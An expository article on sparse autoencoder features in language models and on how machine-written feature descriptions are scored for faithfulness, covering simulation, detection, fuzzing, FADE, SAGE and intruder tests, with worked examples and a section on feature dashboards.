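# Feature dashboards and the faithfulness of machine-written feature descriptions

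## Features, their written descriptions, and what a description claims

A feature description is a short text, often a single phrase, about what one small part of a language model's internal activity represents or does. Another language model usually writes it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, now produce millions of these descriptions because a large model has far more parts than people could examine by hand.

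People mostly read feature descriptions on a dashboard, an interactive page about one feature that shows the description with example texts, statistics and tools for testing it. Descriptions matter for safety work because they can help an auditor decide which of a model's many thousands of features deserve attention. Auditors may need to look inside the model because tests of outward behaviour can miss deception, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

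### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, each layer computes an activation, a long list of numbers, for each token. In some layers, each number comes from a single neuron, one of the model's computing units.

Developers specify how a model learns, but training determines what the numbers inside it stand for. The obvious way to find out what a neuron stands for is to note which texts make it active. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), this works for some neurons and fails for others, often in the same layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text. Researchers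 call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition. A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a model may need to represent many thousands of concepts. Because most concepts are absent from any given token, the model can store them along directions that overlap a little, and the overlap rarely causes problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that these directions, which are set by training, need not line up with the neurons' axes, which are set by the architecture. When they don't line up, one neuron helps represent many concepts.

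Bricken and colleagues add a second reason a neuron can have several meanings, which applies even without superposition. For example, a model might have a single on/off neuron and see four equally common kinds of context, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on for only one kind, the model predicts that token with certainty and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for two unrelated kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so here it favours the neuron with two meanings.

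### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations to look for the overlapping directions. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Each direction $d_i$ is one feature, and $c_i$ is that feature's own activation, meaning how strongly it is present on this token. The SAE computes $c_i$ by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree.

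There are usually many more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. Very few features are active on any one token. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the number was below 60.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

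$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second is the sum of all the feature activations, multiplied by $\alpha$, a weight the researchers choose. A low loss therefore means an accurate copy made from little feature activity. Later designs limit the activity in other ways, for instance by keeping only a fixed number of the largest $c_i$, but they still trade accuracy against sparsity.

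Neither term in the loss measures what a feature means. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, note that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular structure. The loss also doesn't measure a feature's effect on the model's output, as Bricken and colleagues point out about their own training. Researchers hope that sparsity will yield features with one meaning each, although the loss doesn't reward this directly. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, present it as the purpose of the sparsity penalty.

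Training produces a numbered list of directions without names. People or other models have to infer their meanings afterwards, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) starts from this point. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is in any deep sense made of features or features are just a convenient way to describe it after the fact.

### How a description gets written

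The standard procedure for supplying the missing names is older than its use on SAEs. It dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give the steps:

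1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, taken from the model's training text, through GPT-2 XL and record how active every neuron is on every token.
2. For one neuron, select the five excerpts that contain its highest activations. These are its top-activating examples.
3. Show them to GPT-4, the explainer model, as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one.
4. Receive a short description in return.

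A model then grades the description by trying to predict the neuron's activations from it. OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons this way.

GPT-4 wrote its general description of the neuron from five excerpts of 64 tokens each, a total of 320 tokens out of the 3.84 million in the sample. That is about one token in 12,000, all from passages where the neuron was most active.

Within months Cunningham and colleagues had applied the same procedure to SAE features, with results such as "legal terms and court case references" and "actions performed by a subject or object". Little about the procedure depends on whether the unit is a neuron or a feature, since all it needs is one number per token. Paulo and colleagues later built a version for very large dictionaries. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model, showed the explainer 40 examples of 32 tokens for each feature,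 and put the cost at $200 per million features. Descriptions today typically run to 10–20 tokens, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). (A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, skips the dictionary of features and turns an activation directly into text and back again (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).)

The way examples are formatted and selected affects the wording of a description. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of token–activation pairs with the plain excerpt followed by its most active tokens. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the average rating from human judges (five of the paper's authors) rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, the change made no clear difference. Paulo and colleagues found that using only top-activating examples tends to give concise, specific descriptions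 that fit those examples but miss the feature's weaker activity. Sampling evenly from weak to strong activity can produce descriptions too broad to mean much.

Machine-written descriptions also vary in quality, which a list of tidy phrases can hide. On Neuronpedia, a public website of dashboards, the description for unit 2771 in the first listed layer of GPT-2 Small is a remark by GPT-4 Turbo that it could find no pattern. *Follow the Features* (2026), a study that used SAE features to choose training data, took its descriptions from the same site. Three of its most important features had no stored activations to check a description against, and one of those three also had no description. A fourth had both, but its top examples, which were spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in words like "Let's", did not clearly fit the description.

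### Three ways to read "years"

Suppose the explainer model returns the single word "years". A reader can take that word as at least three different claims about the feature.

The *activation claim* is that the feature is active on years and on nothing else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), who provide this example, define the claim exactly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treat a description as standing for a set of strings, such as "2000" and "2001", and the claim is true if the unit's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no string outside it. Someone must first decide which strings belong in the set, and this can be difficult. For example, one of the GPT-4 descriptions they examined was "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves it unclear whether 1995 belongs.

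The *effect claim* is about how the feature affects the output. Here, the claim is that the model uses the feature to work with years. Huang and colleagues also propose testing this by giving the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" while setting the unit to the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the unit carries the year the model is using, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

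The *identity claim* is that the description "years" distinguishes this feature from the others. People rely on this claim whenever they search a dictionary for a concept and treat the result as *the* feature for that concept.

Any one of these can hold while the other two fail:

- A feature might be active on every year in the corpus and on nothing else, while no later layer makes any use of it and twenty other features have the same pattern. Only the activation claim is true.
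- A feature might be active on "since" and "born in", where a year is likely to come next, and raise the probability of year tokens. If several features do this, only the effect claim is true.
- A dictionary might contain a single feature labelled "years" which is really active on all four-digit numbers, prices and postcodes included, and whose effect is to make a closing bracket more likely. Someone who knew only the label would still choose the right feature from the list, so the identity claim holds. As an account of when the feature is active or what it does, the label is wrong.

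Real features come close to these invented cases. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. They call it an output feature, meaning one that causes an easily described property of the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues examined a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the activation, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token. This makes sense for words like "let's", but nobody could have predicted it from the label "apostrophes". The same label would also fit two other features in the study, one active on apostrophes in words like "we'll" and the other in words like "don't".

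The activation and effect claims can differ in accuracy, partly because of how an SAE is built. Liu and Deng stress that a feature has two sets of weights, one that determines when it switches on and one that determines what it then adds to the activation. Some SAEs, including the one Cunningham and colleagues trained, use the same direction for both. Even then, the effect depends on what later layers do with the addition, which a reader can't tell from the input text. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) found a related trade-off among directions that researchers construct for a chosen concept. Directions built from gradients of the model's parameters, which training uses to adjust the model, changed behaviour more than directions built from activations but were worse at detecting the concept.

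Human experts also mix claims about input and output. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that specialists had labelled by hand. The labels include "plural nouns", which describes input, and "promotes plural verbs", which describes output, but nothing marks the difference. "Plural nouns" is the label for 101 different features, so even if the label is true of each one, a reader cannot tell from it which feature is being described.

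The standard pipeline provides direct evidence only about the activation claim, because the explainer model is given only text and activations. OpenAI's announcement of the work acknowledges this with the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the description would be the same in both cases.

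### Encoded, used and faithful

The difference between the activation claim and the effect claim reflects an older distinction between encoded and used information. Information is *encoded* in a model's activations if an outside observer can recover it from them. It is *used* if the model's later computation depends on it, so that altering it changes the output in the corresponding way.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the information encoded in single neurons overlaps with the information the model uses, but is not the same. They studied a multilingual model across nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, such as number and gender, and ranked the neurons by importance for each attribute in three ways. Two of the rankings relied on a classifier trained to read the attribute from the activations. The third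 only compared each neuron's average value between, say, singular and plural words. This third ranking was not the best at identifying neurons from which the attribute could be read, but changing its top neurons affected the model's predictions more than changing those of the other two.

SAE features show the same gap. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Google's Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They had ranked features by how closely their activity was associated with the answer. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. They chose the example after the fact as an illustration, so it shows that the gap can occur,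 but not how often.

*Faithfulness* here means agreement between a description of a feature and the feature's role in the model's computation. A description can therefore predict a feature's activity perfectly and still be unfaithful, if a reader takes it as an account of the feature's role and the feature has a different role or none. Some papers use the word differently. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* treats a score for predicting activations as a measure of how faithful a description is, which substitutes the activation claim for the effect claim. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) applies the word to the SAE itself and asks whether the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ can replace the original $x$ in the rest of the model's computation, a test an SAE could pass even if all its descriptions were wrong.

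Lamsiyah and colleagues separate *semantic interpretability*, a description's power to make predictions that distinguish a feature from alternatives, from *mechanistic faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses. They advise treating any description as a hypothesis. They grade a label's support as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, which is all the support a description has when the explainer model first generates it. They grade the support as stronger if the description correctly predicts where the feature will be active and inactive on text that was not given to the explainer.

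## Prediction tests: can a reader of the description tell when the feature is active?

Researchers can test a description by checking how well it predicts the feature's activations on text that the explainer model never received. A scorer, nearly always another language model, uses only the description to predict where in the text the feature will be active, and researchers compare its predictions with the real activations. The tests differ in what the scorer has to predict and in which texts it gets. Most of the problems with these scores come from the choice of texts.

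### From simulation to yes-or-no questions

Bills and colleagues graded their GPT-2 XL descriptions by *simulation*. The scorer reads a description and a passage and predicts how active the neuron is on each token, from 0 to 10. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still uses this method, and averages the scorer's possible answers, weighted by probability. If the scorer gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4, the predicted activation is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Scale doesn't matter, so predictions that are always half the true value still score 1.

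Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features on 100 texts each would cost $18,700 with the open model Llama 70B and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They proposed two cheaper tests, each costing less than $700 with Llama. They reasoned that an SAE feature is off almost everywhere, so predicting its activity is mostly a matter of predicting whether it is on.

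In *detection*, the scorer reads the description and five short texts, then judges whether the feature is active anywhere in each text. In *fuzzing*, each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the feature is active on the marked tokens.

As an invented example of detection, suppose a feature is active on sour foods, but the explainer model has described it as "citrus fruit". The scorer gets ten texts:

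| Text | Is the feature active? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| a slice of lemon | yes | yes |
| squeeze in the lime | yes | yes |
| half a grapefruit | yes | yes |
| a splash of vinegar | yes | no |
| a spoonful of sour cream | yes | no |
| sweet orange marmalade | no | yes |
| the last bus home | no | no |
| a quarterly tax return | no | no |
| two red bicycles | no | no |
| she rang the bell | no | no |

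The scorer answered yes four times and was right three times, so its *precision* is 3/4, or 0.75. The feature is active on five texts and the scorer found three of them, so its *recall* is 3/5, or 0.60. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The detection score is the share of correct answers, here 7 out of 10, where guessing would get about 5. Low precision means the description covers too much, and low recall means it covers too little. "Citrus fruit" has both faults, but the marmalade row is the only evidence that it covers too much. If that row had contained a random text about football instead, precision would have been 1, even though the description and the feature were the same.

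In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 texts where the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 where it was inactive. The median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, against 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. The scores also agreed reasonably well with people's ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

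A description can score well on one test and badly on another. One description in the study was about linking verbs, which connect a subject to further details about it, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. In fuzzing, the scorer could match the marked word "is" to the description. Detection has no marks, so the scorer had to pick out the sentences that contain a linking verb in the relevant sense, and nearly any sentence might. Another feature, described as active on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. A marked web address is easy to recognise, but it is hard to predict which pieces of the address will activate the feature.

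Testing on texts from the feature's whole range of activation strengths makes it much easier to catch descriptions that are too narrow. One description, written from top-activating examples alone, mentioned only buffers that separate or protect things, and it scored 0.74 on detection. A description written from the whole range also mentioned "buff" and the television character "Buffy", and it scored 0.93. The first would have scored higher on a test that used only top-activating texts. No similar sampling method works for descriptions that are too broad, because the texts that would expose them are among those where the feature is inactive, which is nearly all text.

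### How a high score can hide a broad description

In 2023, Huang and colleagues selected the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that had a simulation score of at least 0.8, which was about 1,700 neurons, or the top 0.6%. They tested a random 300 of these with two sets of sentences per neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each one. For the second, the team searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the description.

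Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50, and F1 was 0.56. On average, then, a neuron was inactive on about a third of the text that matched its description, and half of its activity was on text that didn't match, even though all 300 neurons had high simulation scores, between 0.8 and 1. The correlation between simulation score and F1 was about −0.1. A weak correlation is partly to be expected when the scores vary so little, but choosing the higher-scored descriptions from this group still would not have improved F1.

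These are old results about neurons in a 2019 model, and SAE features are usually easier to describe. The explanation for the gap is more general. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong. The simulation score used ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", and the description predicts them correctly. To expose the error, one of the five random texts has to contain "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the chance is

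$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

or about one test in 200. In the other 199, the half-wrong description can get a perfect score.

Using more random texts helps little. With 100 of them, as in the detection test, the chance of including "2001" at least once is only 9.5%, and a tester would need 693 for an even chance. If one such text did appear among 200, the wrong answer would lower the detection score by half a percentage point. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by writing test sentences from the description itself. Half of their sentences would contain "2001", and precision would be 0.5.

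Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own tests. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random texts where the feature is inactive cover all kinds of topics. Any particular word will rarely appear in them, so they can't show whether a feature is active on that word in general or only in some contexts.

Tests on random text would miss most of the errors that Huang and colleagues found. A neuron described as "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and inactive on days of the week without "on" before them, so its real pattern had more to do with the preposition. Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, was about as active on "major", "drastic" and "enormous". Among 100 descriptions that missed some of their neuron's activity, at least six missed activity on the opposite of the concept they named.

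### Harder texts

An obvious fix is to replace the random inactive texts with harder ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select inactive sentences similar enough to a feature's usual text that a loose description would fit them too. In the example above, more of the inactive texts would mention marmalade and fewer would mention bicycles. The harder test exposed biases in existing methods, whose descriptions tended to be too broad and to treat features with several meanings as if they had one. The paper also splits each description into structured components and refines it step by step by searching a tree of revisions. Both changes improved the quality of the descriptions.

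Testing on similar texts will not catch every overly broad description, though. If a feature is active only on text about lemons and its description is "food", a sentence about roast beef would be a counterexample, but it isn't especially similar to sentences about lemons. To find it, a tester has to start from the description, as Huang and colleagues did.

Descriptions of abstract concepts can fail when tested on deliberate counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examined features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these candidates became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. For the remaining candidates, a language model wrote other non-reasoning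 texts that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. A label like "reasoning" might still do well on a detection test, because the associated words are common in reasoning and rare in random text.

### Features that skip some of their own examples

When a feature is inactive on text that fits its description, the problem may be with the feature rather than the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use the example of a feature that is active on harmful requests. All its top examples may be harmful requests, and "harmful requests" may be the best possible description, but the feature could still be inactive on some harmful requests, or even most of them. Anyone who used the feature to detect harmful requests would then miss those.

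They call the missing quantity *sensitivity*, the probability that a feature is active on text similar to its known examples. To measure it without relying on a description, they collected 15 short examples for each feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the feature is active. In early trials, they also gave GPT-4.1-mini the feature's machine-written description. This made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

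Most features did well. In an SAE with a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2%) with 0.2 or less. Any dashboard would present these features as well understood.

Tian and colleagues checked whether the texts that failed to activate the feature they were written for were bad imitations by GPT-4.1-mini. They mixed 62 of these texts with real examples and with texts written for other features, then rated them all without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. So most of the failures were due to the features rather than to poor imitation.

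Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. One known cause is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays off because a more specific one such as "algebra" is on. Training encourages this because the penalty on activity is smaller for one active feature than for two. The figures may overstate SAEs' sensitivity, because the study left out rare features and those that need more than about 20 tokens of context, which together made up 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs.

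A detection test takes its active texts from places where the feature is known to be active, and picks its inactive texts at random. The sample therefore rarely includes texts that match the description but don't activate the feature, so the test can't pick up low sensitivity. It can't pick up "2001" for the same reason.

### Four scores instead of one

If a single score can hide this much, it makes sense to report several. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose four.

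*Clarity* measures whether someone could use the description to write text that activates the feature. A language model writes texts from the description, and the test compares the feature's activation on them with its activation on ordinary text. If $P$ is the share of pairs, each with one written and one ordinary text, in which the written text has the higher activation, clarity is $|2P - 1|$. It is 0 when the feature's activations are no different on the two kinds of text and 1 when they don't overlap.

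*Responsiveness* uses the same formula on natural text. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score measures how well the feature's activation separates the texts that express it from those that don't.

*Purity* measures whether a feature's strongest activations occur on texts that fit the description. The test ranks the rated texts by activation. For each text that fits, it calculates the share of fitting texts up to and including that one. Purity is the average of these shares. If only the first and third texts fit, purity is the average of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. A feature with several unrelated meanings will score badly if its description names only one.

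*Faithfulness* tests the effect claim. The researchers change the feature's activation while the model writes and measure the largest resulting increase in how often the concept appears in the output.

The separate scores help to show what is wrong with a description. For example, one feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt" but had the description "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because natural texts that strongly activate the feature contain the word "belt". Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts will write about clothing instead of using the expression.

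Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 randomly chosen units in each of several sets from Gemma 2 2B. These are some of the averages:

| Units and source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000-feature SAE, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 65,000-feature SAE, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 16,000-feature SAE, Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
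| 65,000-feature SAE, Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neurons, Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Clarity is lower than responsiveness in every row, and the gap is wider for SAE features than for neurons. SAE features are more specific, so a roughly right description is less likely to produce text that activates them. The larger dictionary does worse on all four measures, whoever wrote the descriptions. Wider SAEs divide concepts more finely, and Puri and colleagues suspect that the explainer model has difficulty describing the finer distinctions.

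They also re-examined a set of neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B that had high simulation scores, and found that many had low purity. Keeping only the top 10% by simulation score improved clarity and responsiveness only slightly, and it lowered purity. The model that wrote these descriptions had been trained on ones selected for high simulation scores, and it seems to have learned to write descriptions that score well on that test.

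### Descriptions that somebody has tried to refute

SAGE, a system by Han and colleagues, tests hypotheses before it writes the description, whereas the tests above all grade a finished description. It starts from ten top-activating examples and proposes four hypotheses about the feature. For each hypothesis, it writes a test sentence, runs the sentence through the model under study, and measures the feature's activation. It then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different sentence. When no hypotheses are left to test, it combines the accepted ones into a description. SAGE uses OpenAI's GPT-5 for all the language tasks.

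One feature had the ordinary description "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature supposedly responded to locks and synchronisation in multithreaded code. SAGE confirmed this in several programming languages and also tested "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate the feature. SAGE wrote this close negative itself, without having to find one in a corpus.

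Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-step method on four layers of each of three models, using GPT-5 for both methods. They measured a simulation score and *generative accuracy*, the share of sentences written from the description that activated the feature to at least half its maximum strength in the original examples. Averaged over the twelve layers, the simulation score was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method, and generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method.

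The baseline figures are more informative than SAGE's improvement over them. Ordinary descriptions by a strong model predicted activations fairly well, yet only three in ten of the sentences written from them strongly activated the feature. SAGE writes test sentences and keeps the hypotheses whose sentences activate the feature, so it naturally does best on a measure of whether sentences activate the feature. The sample was also small, with ten features per layer. The paper calls generative accuracy a measure of "causal validity", but it only tests whether text causes the feature to activate and doesn't measure what the feature then does to the model's output.

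SAGE's descriptions are precise but long. One of them, for a feature active on word pieces ending in "m", ranks the preceding vowels by how strongly they activate the feature, distinguishes capitals from lower case and notes occasional activity elsewhere. Paulo and colleagues point out that current scores don't factor in length, although shorter descriptions are generally more useful. A description that listed every activating text in the corpus would score very well without explaining anything about the feature.

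### The vagueness of English

A prediction test needs a definite prediction, but English descriptions are often too ambiguous to provide one. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This could mean that the neuron is active on all sentence-ending punctuation and most active on full stops, or that it is active only on full stops. The two readings lead to opposite predictions about question marks. The phrase "related to", which appears in more than 30% of the GPT-4 neuron descriptions, is also ambiguous. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food, or mozzarella, or both. Someone reading a stored description can't ask a follow-up question to find out which meaning was intended, as they could in conversation.

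A score therefore depends partly on how the scorer interprets the description's wording. Paulo and colleagues' instructions for both detection and fuzzing include worked answers for the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the detection answers, a sentence about a defensive end doesn't match the description, although one about tackles and guards does. In the fuzzing answers, the marked word "end" in "Defensive end" counts as correct.

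Scorers disagree most where descriptions are vague. Puri and colleagues had several models rate whether texts expressed a description's concept not at all, partly, or clearly, and used GPT-4o's ratings as the reference. The smaller GPT-4o mini agreed with 93% of the "not" ratings and 79% of the "clearly" ratings, but only 45% of the "partly" ratings. Their method, FADE, discards the partly matching texts before it computes responsiveness and purity. This makes the scores more stable but removes the borderline cases on which readers are likely to differ. GPT-4o rated more texts as partial matches (24,766) than as clear ones (19,716).

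Newer methods try to discourage vague wording. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells its judge model to be conservative about descriptions such as "things" or "important words", and about broad comma-separated lists. Huang and colleagues suggest that a restricted form of English with fixed meanings might work, but that readers would need training to understand it, so a programming language may be the better choice. A short piece of code could describe a feature that is active on "can't", but it is harder to imagine code that describes a feature for sarcasm.

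### Scoring without a description

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, assess features without using written descriptions. They object to the usual tests' assumption that a feature is interpretable only if a short phrase can express its meaning. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, whether or not the person can say how. This is plausible, since people can recognise faces and musical styles without being able to explain how.

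Paulo and Belrose's main test is *intruder detection*. The judge gets five short texts, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model and were right 64% of the time, or 78% when the texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

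Together with the ordinary tests, the intruder test can separate two kinds of failure. If people can spot the intruder but a scorer with the description can't predict when the feature is active, the description is at fault. If people can't spot the intruder either, there may be no clear pattern to describe. Human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing but only 0.48 with detection, so a feature could score well on the intruder test and poorly on one of the others.

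A variant of the test helps show whether one phrase can describe a feature. The judge sees five texts that all activate the same feature and has to pick the one that does so at a different strength. If a feature marked only the presence of one concept, strong and weak examples would look alike and the judge would do no better than chance, or 20%. With four texts from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. With four weak texts and one strong one, it did worse than chance, at about 13%. Weak activations often occur on recognisably different text, so one phrase may not cover both the weak and the strong ones.

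Random negatives are still a problem in intruder detection. The intruder is a text that activates another feature, and it is usually about a different subject. A person could pick out a tax return from texts about lemons, limes and vinegar without noticing that the other texts are all about sour things.

### What a high score supports

A high detection or fuzzing score is evidence for the activation claim, at least for the kinds of texts tested. Its practical usefulness depends on base rates. Suppose a description scores 0.9 on detection, with 10% errors on active and inactive texts alike, and the feature is active on one text in a thousand. In a million ordinary texts, the scorer would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 active ones but also flag 99,900 inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. If all the errors were on active texts, every flag would be right, and the detection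 score would still be 0.9. Reporting precision and recall separately, on a realistic mix of texts, would distinguish these cases.

A direct way to test whether predictions are good enough to stand in for a feature is to replace the feature's activations with them while the model runs. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results.

A high score gives little support to the identity claim, because the scorer never has to distinguish the feature from others with similar activation patterns. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even an SAE with partly random components can score 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one.

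Simulation, detection and fuzzing provide no direct evidence for the effect claim, since none of them involves the model's output. FADE's fourth measure, faithfulness, does involve the output, and its scores hardly change with the others. When Puri and colleagues gave the explainer model 20 worked examples instead of none, clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61 and faithfulness fell from 0.17 to 0.16. Of the four kinds of description they compared, those based only on a feature's promoted tokens had the lowest clarity and the highest faithfulness, at 0.29 against 0.21 for Puri and colleagues' own descriptions. Even 0.29 is low, although the measure gives no credit to features that suppress a concept.

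## Inspection by people: how feature dashboards are used and how well they work

A person inspecting a feature on a dashboard has more evidence than a scorer does. The dashboard shows some information about the feature's output as well as its input, and the person can test the feature on new text. This lets them catch mistakes that detection and fuzzing miss, but only if they look beyond the examples shown.

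### What a dashboard shows

The usual dashboard layout comes from the feature pages that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 with their study of a one-layer language model. *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to its own pages, calls most of the site's dashboards "Anthropic-style". By late 2026, Neuronpedia's search tool covered more than 50 million features and other directions.

The *description* is at the top left, sometimes with a score out of 100 from a prediction test. Visitors can vote on it or add their own. The description is normally an activation claim, though the page doesn't label it as one, and visitors who search for a concept also treat it as an identity claim. The search can match a query to the wording of descriptions, so a feature with a bad description may never appear in the results.

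The *top-activating examples* are short passages with the active tokens highlighted. They are evidence for the activation claim, but they leave out weaker activations, all text where the feature is inactive, and most of the context. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) tested the SAEfarer dashboard with five PhD students, who often asked to see the whole document. Some snippets were too short to show what the feature represented. Copying a snippet into the page's test box could also give different activations, because the original ones also depended on words outside the snippet.

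The *activation histogram* shows how often the feature is active at each strength, and the *density* is the share of all tokens on which it is active. Density is a quick way to check whether a description is too narrow. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the corpus that Bricken and colleagues used. If a feature labelled "Arabic script" were active on 2% of all tokens in the corpus, at least nine-tenths of the tokens that activated it would have to be something else. The histogram doesn't show what those other tokens are, so the page also needs examples from each part of the activation range, which Anthropic's pages include.

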